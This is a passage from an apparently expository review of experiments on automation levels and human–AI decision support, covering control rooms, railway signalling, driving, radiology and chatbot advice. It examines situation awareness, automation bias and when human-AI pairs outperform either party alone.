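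Endsley and David Kaber described the second experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people worked on a simulated control task during which the automation failed several times. Endsley and Kaber divided the task into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it, and assigned these functions to the person or the computer in different combinations. Performance improved most when the computer implemented the action, but only while the automation worked. People who had not been implementing actions recovered less well after a failure. When the computer selected the option, workload was lower and situation awareness was higher, though performance was only slightly better.

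The result most relevant to shared work is that the person and the computer performed significantly worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. One possible reason is that comparing two sets of options takes time while the situation keeps changing. Grid operators may face a similar arrangement if GridOptions one day lets them enter their own remedies alongside the tool's. They have hours to plan and know their grid well, so their performance might suffer much less. Still, the experiment is a reason to test such a feature before assuming it would help.

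### Pooling 18 experiments

Experiments of this kind are mostly small, and they disagree. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the main attempt to combine them, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that their group published in 2014. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the analysts worked with ranks. They first ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom. They then ranked the same conditions by performance, workload or awareness, and treated two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Finally, they compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation:

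τ = (A − R) / √(N₁ × N₂)

In the formula, A is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated condition had the higher score, and R is the number in which it had the lower score. N₁ is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and N₂ is the number that differ in score. Tau is +1 if ranking the conditions by automation and by score gives the same order, and −1 if it gives opposite orders.

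Suppose an experiment compares three aids. After the aids fail, people do equally well with the first two and significantly worse with the most automated one. Of the three pairs of aids, two show worse performance with more automation and one is tied, so tau is −2 / √(3 × 2), or −0.82. Tau would be the same whether people were five seconds or five minutes slower with the third aid, because it is calculated from ranks and ignores the size of the differences.

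The analysts averaged tau across the experiments that measured each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Results as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, no relation in 3, worse in 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, little or no relation in 3, better in 1 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, no relation in 4, higher in 2 |
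| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in 5, no relation in 4, higher in 2 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but the evidence for the gain in routine performance is by far the strongest. The evidence is weakest for workload, where the test statistic was 1.28, below the critical value of 1.36 listed in the meta-analysis. The awareness result is hard to interpret because the analysts combined direct tests such as SAGAT with mistakes that they took as signs of lost awareness. These mistakes included following wrong advice, which people can do for other reasons.

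An average of ranks can also hide where an effect comes from. Endsley and Kaber found lower workload when the computer selected the option, yet in the meta-analysis their experiment has one of the strongest positive correlations between automation and workload (+0.80). Both results can be true, because automation may reduce effort at one stage and increase it at another. A designer who saw only the average would not know which stage to automate.

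The analysts also proposed that automation becomes much riskier when it crosses the boundary from analysing information to selecting actions, which is roughly where a grid tool stops forecasting overloads and starts recommending switches. The proposed explanation is that people remember a situation better when they have to come up with the action themselves. In six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, the average correlation between automation and routine performance was +0.68, although the values listed for the six experiments average 0.74. The correlation with return-to-manual performance was −0.90.

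The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. Their values were −0.82 and −1.00, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch in Berlin ran both. The experiment with the value of −1.00 found no relation between automation and situation awareness, so it is not evidence that lost awareness caused the poor recovery. The other experiment, from 2012, suggests that the boundary is in a different place.

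### Three aids for a failing life-support system

Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits automatically. When a part failed, such as a valve sticking open or a sensor breaking, each student had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair.

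One group of 14 did all this without help. A second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a third had an aid that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid did both and carried out all the actions once the student agreed. Everyone worked manually for 40 minutes, then for three more 40-minute periods with their aid if they had one, and then manually again.

The most automated aid gave the best results in routine use. Students using it ordered the correct repair after 21 seconds on average, against about 28 seconds with the other two aids. When a fault occurred, oxygen was out of range for 103 seconds, against 143 with the aid that gave only a diagnosis and 138 with the aid that also listed actions. Workload also fell most in the group with the most automated aid. These students were faster partly because they checked less. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but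 students with the most automated aid accepted them sooner, and for the most complex faults they more often skipped the tests that would have confirmed them.

After the aids were removed, no group showed signs of having become worse at diagnosis, and students identified faults faster than they had at the start. The only sign of lost skill was in oxygen control. Students who had carried out the actions themselves improved at it between the first period and the last, while those whose aid had acted for them got slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak. The difference became statistically significant when they combined the first two aided groups and compared them with the third.

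This is the same pattern as in the worked example above, with the same tau of −0.82. The loss appeared only when the aid carried out actions, not when it just recommended them. The boundary is therefore one stage later in this experiment than in the meta-analysis. If this result generalises, an AI could recommend a remedy without harming the operator's manual skill, as long as the operator still carried out the remedy.

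Students also had the same formal authority with all three aids, because nothing happened until they decided. The aids differed only in how much of the work they did. Requiring consent preserves an operator's right to refuse, but the experiment suggests that skill comes from doing the work. A grid operator could therefore approve every switching action and still lose practice if the software operated the breakers.

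Near the end of the period with aids, each aid gave one wrong diagnosis. Six of the 14 students using the diagnosis-only aid followed it, as did seven using the aid that also recommended actions and five using the aid that carried them out. The differences between the aids are too small to be meaningful in groups of this size. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

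Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues think many of the 11 looked at the numbers without taking them in. In a control room log of which screens operators opened, these students would appear to have checked the diagnosis.

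An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) used essentially the same task but compared aids that differed in authority. One aid recommended actions, and another carried them out unless the person vetoed them. According to Manzey and colleagues, people with the veto aid did better after the automation failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. This is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. However, the veto aid always waited a fixed time before acting, so people could not speed up the repair by agreeing quickly and had less reason to skip the check. The benefit may have come from that delay, or from practice, which also had strong effects. A system that gives the operator 30 seconds to object might not produce the same benefit.

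### Do professionals show the same effects?

Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that laboratory results of this kind reveal little about complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that more automation reduced it. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no effect. The average loss in return-to-manual performance therefore comes entirely from students, most of whom had learned the task a few hours or days earlier. None of the 18 experiments trained people for the automation's first failure, whereas pilots and nuclear operators regularly practise emergencies.

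Automation can also harm professionals' performance. The fourth experiment, by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), tested airline pilots in a flight simulator as ice formed on the wings or the tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Manzey and colleagues report that both aids helped when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the aid, and the drop was larger for the aid that recommended an action. This fits the proposed boundary between analysing and selecting, but the experiment did not test how pilots fly after losing an aid.

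Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, described in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale power-plant simulator, with different degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The expected fall in workload did not appear, nor did the expected harm to performance during failures. The rise in awareness was large. In their preliminary figures for what appears to be the same experiment, the level of automation accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in awareness scores, leaving aside variation from other factors in the design.

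Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failure in the experiment was a plant valve that did not close, while the procedure system kept working. A system that helps people manage faults may well improve their response to a fault, but this does not show what they would do if the system itself stopped or gave wrong instructions. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether improvements there led to worse performance during failures. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real difference in how crews handled failures.

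Wickens and colleagues also object to the awareness measure, which asked crews to judge how important various plant readings were in a given situation. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, which is what someone taking over needs to know. The crews' own ratings also moved in the opposite direction to this measure, with crews reporting more signs of being out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight.

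The reply is convincing on return-to-manual performance, because nobody in the experiment had to return to manual work after a system failure. It is less convincing on awareness. According to the lumberjack effect, people lose awareness while the automation is working, so an experiment can test that claim without a failure. A small sample can hide a real effect, but it doesn't easily explain a large, statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. The argument over the measure remains, and another experiment could settle it by freezing the simulator and asking crews for the current state of specific valves.

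The nuclear result is also useful in practice, whichever side is right about the lumberjack effect. Control room crews have to deal with broken valves and tripped lines as well as broken software. A machine that helps them through plant failures without harming their performance could be worth having, even if they would struggle during the rarer hours when it is out of service. Service records and accident reports are needed to establish how rare those hours are and whether accidents follow when crews have lost track of the situation.

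### Railway signallers during a disruption

Railway signallers in Britain have worked for decades with software that acts without their approval. Automatic Route Setting reads the timetable, chooses routes for approaching trains, resolves conflicts between trains and sets the signals and points. A simpler system, auto-routes, sends every train along a path the signaller fixed in advance. The signaller can intervene in both systems.

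In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared these two systems with manual route setting. Six signallers from a London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, worked through the same half-hour scenario in a training simulator under all three arrangements. After 15 minutes, the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

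| Arrangement | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure | Timetable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaller sets every route | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Auto-routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| Automatic Route Setting | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

Workload was lowest with Automatic Route Setting throughout, but it also rose most steeply with it when the platform closed. Signallers who had been watching the software then had to route trains around the closure. Compared with manual work, the software reduced workload by 2.6 points before the closure and 1.8 points after it, so it helped less when signallers had more to do. Human-factors researchers call automation clumsy when it relieves operators in quiet periods and burdens them in busy ones.

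Auto-routes produced about two-thirds of the gain in timetable score that Automatic Route Setting did, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. Balfe and colleagues conclude that a middle level of automation may provide much of the benefit at lower cost and complexity. Six people are too few to show that the two systems perform equally well, but given this result, anyone who wants the more complex one bears some burden of proof.

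The signallers also found their own way to control the software. They used "reminders", which are markers placed on a piece of track or a signal to stop trains from using it. Reminders are mainly for safety, and the signallers needed them under all three arrangements after the platform closed. But they spent several times as long placing them when Automatic Route Setting was running, because blocking a route was an easy way to stop the software from choosing it, in effect vetoing the route in advance.

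These results support letting a machine act, but the experiment did not measure the main drawbacks we would expect from Bainbridge's argument. Balfe and colleagues left out situation awareness because nobody had a validated way to measure it in signalling. The software never stopped completely, so no signaller had to return to manual work after relying on it. The timetable score covers the whole half hour, so it can't show how well each arrangement handled the closure. Real shifts also last for hours, and delays can spread for longer than 15 minutes.

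### Partly automated driving

Many more experiments have studied drivers. In partly automated driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. This is shared authority, because the car acts without waiting for approval and the driver can override it at any time. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared partly automated driving with manual driving. Nineteen of the studies were on real roads and 22 were in simulators.

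They found no overall difference in workload. The average standardised change was 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15, where positive numbers mean that manual driving was more demanding. On this scale, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Their tests also showed signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with no effect may be missing from the literature. Such bias tends to exaggerate differences, so a large hidden effect on workload is less likely.

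The results depend somewhat on how researchers measure workload. Drivers tended to rate manual driving as harder, but the difference was not statistically significant. In five studies where drivers had a secondary task during both manual and automated driving, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding (0.58). When researchers timed responses to a light, sound or vibration, drivers responded slightly more slowly with the automation on. Slower responses normally suggest higher workload, but Vasta and Biondi point out that a bored driver may also respond slowly. In a road study of 16 drivers by Stapel and colleagues (2019), drivers said automated driving was less demanding but responded more slowly while doing it.

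The effect on where drivers looked was clearer. With the automation on, they looked at the road less and at other things more, a medium-sized effect of 0.51 with no sign of publication bias. They also did more secondary tasks, such as texting or using the radio, but this result depends on three groups of drivers in simulators, where the effect was 0.76. On real roads it was 0.11 and not statistically significant. Drivers may be more willing to pick up a phone in a simulator because they can't be hurt there.

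Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look for something else to do when driving becomes too easy. If so, an unchanged workload score can be misleading, because drivers may have shifted their effort from the road to the touchscreen. The same could happen in a control room, where operators relieved of routine work may take on other tasks and pay less attention to the process. Whether that is harmful would depend on the tasks and on how quickly the operator might have to take over.

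In the driving studies and the railway experiment, drivers and signallers either did the work themselves or let the machine do it, so these studies did not compare a machine that acts with one that only advises. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to have made this comparison with professional operators, and some of the newest work examines how to inform a supervisor who has already handed over control. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 postgraduate students and research staff to watch for vehicles or drones converging on a simulated autonomous vehicle.

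A vest that vibrated to indicate the location of hazards increased participants' ratings of their own awareness without increasing workload, even when the screens were off and the vest was their only source of information. These ratings need some caution because, as Wang and colleagues note, an earlier comparison found that the questionnaire was more closely related to people's confidence than to what they knew. The participants also only reported hazards and never had to take control.

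### Moving tasks as workload changes

If automation helps least at busy moments, one response is adaptive allocation, in which the machine takes over tasks as the operator's workload rises and returns them as it falls. A signaller might set routes by hand on a quiet afternoon and receive help when a platform closes. Signallers would then get practice during quiet periods and relief during busy ones, the reverse of what happened to those using Automatic Route Setting.

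Kaber and Endsley (2004) studied levels of automation and adaptive automation in a simulated control task. In the 2014 meta-analysis, more automation in their experiment correlated with better routine performance (+0.60), lower workload (−0.60) and slightly better situation awareness (+0.26). These correlations are for the level of automation, so they don't show whether switching between levels had any added benefit. Balfe and colleagues report that Kaber and Endsley also thought monitoring might add to workload, which would partly offset the work saved by automating a task.

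An adaptive system also has to take over the right task. Kaber and colleagues (2006) later studied adaptive automation using a task based on air traffic control. According to Balfe and colleagues, workload fell most when the machine gathered information or carried out actions. Automating analysis and decisions reduced it less, perhaps because people kept making their own decisions to check the machine's. In the 1999 experiment, however, having the computer select the option reduced workload. A rule that moves decisions to the machine whenever the operator is busy might therefore work in some jobs but not in others.

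The driving studies suggest that response times would not help an adaptive system tell an overloaded operator from a bored one. The railway experiment also suggests that busy periods are often unusual ones, when the machine may be least reliable. Balfe and colleagues write that Automatic Route Setting can't be relied on to choose correctly during disruption, because its rules don't cover every circumstance. If an adaptive system gave Automatic Route Setting more authority whenever the signaller was overloaded, it would do so just when the signaller had most reason to check the machine's decisions. Adaptive allocation therefore has to track the machine's reliability as well as the operator's workload.

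More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning worry that if the best level of automation depends on the moment and on the operator's state, researchers may end up describing one situation after another without finding rules that designers can use. They cite a working group that reported to the US aviation regulator in 2013, which found that several airlines had begun with a fixed ladder of automation levels and dropped it after some experience. The autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer can be on or off independently, so the combinations did not fit on a ladder. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

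## Experiments in which the AI only recommends

Under decision support, the operator can reject anything the AI recommends. This protects people from the AI's errors only if the operator can tell good advice from bad. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The opposite error, under-reliance, means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. If people make few enough errors of both kinds, the human and the AI together may do better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. Experiments with AI advice show how often that happens, and how much the person who makes the final decision controls the outcome.

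### Is the pair better than its stronger member?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

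The analysis expresses each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points lower. Pairs did clearly better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

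| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. The last two rows compare people using the AI with either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, so they don't show that a weaker AI helps people more. When the person was better, 0.46 is also the person's gain from having the AI. When the AI was better, people gained more (0.74) but still did worse than the AI alone.

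In one set of experiments in the analysis, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which scored 73 per cent by itself. Someone who took the AI's answer in a random 78 per cent of cases would also reach 69 per cent, so this result doesn't require any skill in telling good advice from bad. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the pair 90. Choosing at random between the person's answer and the AI's can't produce that result, because it would give a score between 73 and 81. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

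Comparing people assisted by AI with the better of people alone and the AI alone is a demanding test, because researchers identify the better one after seeing the results, whereas an organisation has to choose beforehand. Where law or safety rules out letting the AI act alone, it matters more whether assisted people do better than people alone. But an organisation deciding whether to let the AI act alone needs to compare assisted people with the AI. In these experiments, when the AI was better than people, human review usually made its results worse.

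Most of the AI in those experiments predates today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Pairs again did better than people alone (0.53, from 1,955 results) and worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval for the loss overlaps the earlier one, so there is no good evidence that the loss has grown. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so most researchers still don't test whether the person improves on the machine.

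AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. This evidence is weak support for dividing the work, because the experiments that did so may also differ from the others in other ways.

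### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

A large experiment with radiologists gives a more detailed explanation of why pairs fall short. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. They saw the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI saw only the image. Five senior chest radiologists set the standard for a correct answer.

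The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own readings would have been even more accurate. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not. When they saw the predictions, the radiologists moved their estimates closer to them, reducing the average gap by 18 per cent, and took about 4 per cent longer. The advice improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, so the average effect was close to zero.

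Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log-odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without the AI)

An ideal reasoner would have b = d = 1 and count only what the AI adds to their own reading. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

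An example with invented figures shows the combined effect of these mistakes. Suppose that a condition affects 10 per cent of patients, that a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow puts the chance at 20 per cent, and that the AI puts it at 50 per cent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves to about 34 per cent. This is too much reliance on the AI if it reacted to the same shadow, because its prediction then adds nothing and the radiologist should have stayed at 20 per cent. It is too little if the AI picked up entirely separate evidence, because the right answer is then about 69 per cent.

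Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help, but when its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. This approach resembles learning to defer, but the findings also give a reason not to show the AI's prediction to the human who takes over a case.

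The argument is convincing for these readers, who performed about as well as the radiologists who had first read the images. But they had only instructions and fifty practice examples to learn how the AI behaved, and they might learn to combine the evidence better after months of use with feedback. The main analysis covers two broad findings on a chest X-ray. If a radiologist has to examine the same image for other conditions anyway, handing those two to the AI would save less time than the calculation implies.

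### When the AI gradually fails

The radiologists' AI was equally reliable throughout, but a person with the last word might be more useful when an AI starts to malfunction. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Participants had learned beforehand that the AI was 96 per cent accurate in validation, but in the experiment its accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first block to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent.

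Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before classifying each recording. The others gave their own answer first and could then revise it, a technique called cognitive forcing. The researchers hoped that people who had already committed to a judgement would be quicker to notice when the AI was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. They did worse than the AI while it was working well. As it failed, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging unaided. Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. In that block the experimenters also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so the AI's errors were not the only change, and the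 gap does not show that answering first does harm.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Those who answered first became less confident in their own answers over the experiment, even though their unaided accuracy did not fall. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it.

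### "Cognitive surrender"

People follow wrong advice more often when they ask for it themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

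In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71 per cent right when the chatbot was set to answer correctly and 32 per cent when it was set to answer wrongly. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People with access were also 12 percentage points more confident in their answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny.

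The 80 per cent figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Many people would have given its wrong answers anyway, and those who consulted it may have been the ones who found the puzzles hardest. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm. Access to the chatbot also raised accuracy overall, to about 51 per cent if half of its answers were right. If people behaved the same way whatever its quality, access would raise average accuracy as long as the chatbot was right on more than 36 per cent of puzzles. Following an AI without much scrutiny can therefore be a reasonable policy, though people can adopt it without knowing how good the AI is.

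Participants in the experiments were free to write any answer, yet their accuracy differed by almost 40 percentage points depending on what the chatbot had been set to say. A chatbot can therefore have a large influence without any formal authority. Wharton Executive Education (2026), which presents the research to managers, goes further and describes AI as being as influential in today's decision making as intuition and deliberation. Experiments with seven puzzles per person can't establish that.

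### Rejecting good advice

Under-reliance can be just as harmful, but it is harder to notice because the resulting mistakes look like ordinary human error. In the hotel-review experiment, people scored four percentage points lower than they would have by accepting every answer, and in the first block of the heart-sound experiment the gap was about nine points. The radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have, although only 16 per cent of them thought it inaccurate, so a low opinion of the AI doesn't explain most of their under-reliance.

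*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* reports a similar problem with heart ultrasound scans. Five cardiologists looked for a severely narrowed valve, with and without an AI's guidance. None accepted its recommendations consistently, and those who accepted more generally improved more. Two improved significantly. The average score rose slightly, from 0.865 to 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the gain narrowly missed statistical significance. With five cardiologists, the link between acceptance and improvement is only suggestive, but a study that counted just how often people followed wrong advice could easily miss it.

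Time pressure can also make people reject good advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants followed 80 per cent of the chatbot's right answers when they had no time limit, but 67 per cent when they had 30 seconds per puzzle. The rate for wrong answers hardly changed. Some participants may have run out of time, which counted as an error. For an operator with a deadline, consulting an AI takes up some of the time left to act, even when the advice is good.

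### Explanations, judging first and other remedies

A common proposal is for the AI to explain its advice so that people can see when the reasoning is bad. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations did not significantly change the pair's performance. In the 2026 update, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its advice, but this comes from an exploratory comparison between different experiments. It also doesn't show that explanations help the pair outperform whichever of the two does better alone.

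The most important test of an explanation is whether it helps people reject wrong advice, and many studies don't include it. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when AI advice came with markings on the image, and those who were not specialists in the task benefited considerably. However, all of the advice was correct, so the markings could have improved accuracy just by making any advice, right or wrong, more convincing. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its wrong answers, and people usually followed those answers.

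The evidence on judging first is also mixed. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially when explanations came first. This seems to conflict with the heart-sound experiment, but people who judge first may reject more good advice along with the bad, so deferring less doesn't necessarily make them right more often.

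Recording first judgements could still help the organisation, even if it does nothing for the individual. If people were right 80 per cent of the time unaided and their errors were independent of the AI's, then at the reliability levels in the heart-sound experiment they would disagree with the AI in 26 per cent of cases in the first block, 44 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and 80 per cent in the last. A hospital that tracked disagreements across many clinicians could spot a malfunction that most of them had missed. This fits Schlicker and colleagues' view that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect such failures.

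In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that decision aids present evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one, so that people can test their own ideas against the evidence. This addresses a weakness of explanations, which mostly justify an answer the AI has already chosen. But an AI can select evidence as badly as it selects answers, and the evaluation of GridOptions, which works in roughly this way, did not cover that problem. Weighing evidence also takes time, so the approach suits planning a day ahead better than responding to an overload within minutes.

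The clearest improvement in these experiments came from rewards and feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right answers. But the feedback also improved unaided performance. With rewards and feedback, wrong answers from the chatbot still left people 19 percentage points below their unaided accuracy, compared with 12 points in the control group. Immediate feedback is rare in practice. A radiologist may never learn whether a reading was right, and a grid operator who rejects a remedy doesn't find out what it would have done.

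### Letting the more confident party decide

If people are poor at choosing between their own answer and the AI's, a rule could determine which to use. In *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that selects the answer of whichever party is more confident. This is a form of shared authority, because the AI's answer can be used even when the operator objects.

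One online experiment had 100 participants, 80 of whom were included in the analysis. In each of 100 trials, a participant steered two simulated robots through a doorway and judged which one responded with less delay. Both the participant and the AI gave an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and the participant could then change their answer. The AI was a simulation that was right 70 per cent of the time and drew its confidence ratings from earlier human participants. Its confidence was a good guide to whether it was right in one version and a poor guide in the other.

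With the better-calibrated AI, the confidence rule was right in 64.3 per cent of cases, compared with 60.2 per cent when the participant made the final decision. Elsewhere, the paper gives 75.0 per cent for the same rule with the same AI, and 70.5 per cent with the poorly calibrated one. The lower figures may cover only cases where the human and the AI disagreed, but the paper doesn't make this clear. With the poorly calibrated AI, the more accurate party, human or AI, did slightly better than the rule. The paper calls this difference highly significant, but its reported test statistic of 1.15 is far too small for that.

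Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the rule will work. Suppose a person and an AI each give only two estimates, 10 per cent and 60 per cent, and both are well calibrated, so the event occurs in 10 per cent of the cases given the first estimate and 60 per cent of those given the second. In 150 invented cases, their estimates might combine as follows.

| Person's estimate | AI's estimate | Cases | Cases in which the event occurs |
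|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 40 | 20 |
| 60% | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 60% | 10 | 10 |

Each party alone is right in 120 cases. The confidence rule is right in only 110. It follows the party whose estimate is further from 50 per cent, so it chooses an estimate of 10 per cent over one of 60 per cent, and this makes it follow the wrong party every time the two disagree. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove more generally, in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, that when nothing further is known about how the two sets of estimates are related, a fixed rule for combining them is safe in every situation only if it in effect always follows the same party.

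The rule may work much better for real pairs than in this example, and the robot experiment suggests that it does for some. But an organisation would need records of past disagreements before relying on it. Operators who know that the more confident answer wins also have a reason to exaggerate their confidence, which would gradually make their ratings useless.

### The trouble with planted errors

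Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the heart-sound AI was wrong in half the cases. An AI that was wrong this often would probably not stay in use for long. The error rate can change which remedy looks best.

An experiment with many planted AI errors could make a warning look useful even though it would increase errors in real use. Suppose, with invented figures, that each question has two possible answers, and that people reject 5 per cent of the AI's right answers and follow 80 per cent of its wrong ones. A warning makes them more sceptical, so they reject 15 per cent of the right answers and follow 40 per cent of the wrong ones. If the AI is right in 50 of 100 cases, the warning reduces people's errors from 42.5 to 27.5. If the AI is right in 90, the warning increases their errors from 12.5 to 17.5. With these figures, the warning helps only if the AI is right less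 than 80 per cent of the time.

The results also depend on which cases the experimenters choose for the AI to get wrong. A real AI may fail mostly on cases that people also find hard, where a human check helps least. It may also fail on cases that people find easy, such as a corrupted image, where even a hurried check would help. The overall error rate doesn't distinguish between these situations.

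Researchers plant so many errors because they need enough to measure how people respond. If an AI were wrong once in 200 cases, an experiment with 48 people and 40 cases each would contain about ten errors, and roughly four in five participants would never see one. But with errors this frequent, the experiments leave out the situation that operators of a good system are most likely to face, in which the first serious mistake comes after months of sound advice.

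## Breast-screening trials: one AI in several roles

Breast-screening trials show how doctors work with an AI that makes its own mistakes, and the results affect patients' care. The task is to judge whether a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is normal or suspicious. Screening finds cancer in roughly 5 women in every 1,000, so nearly all the images are normal.

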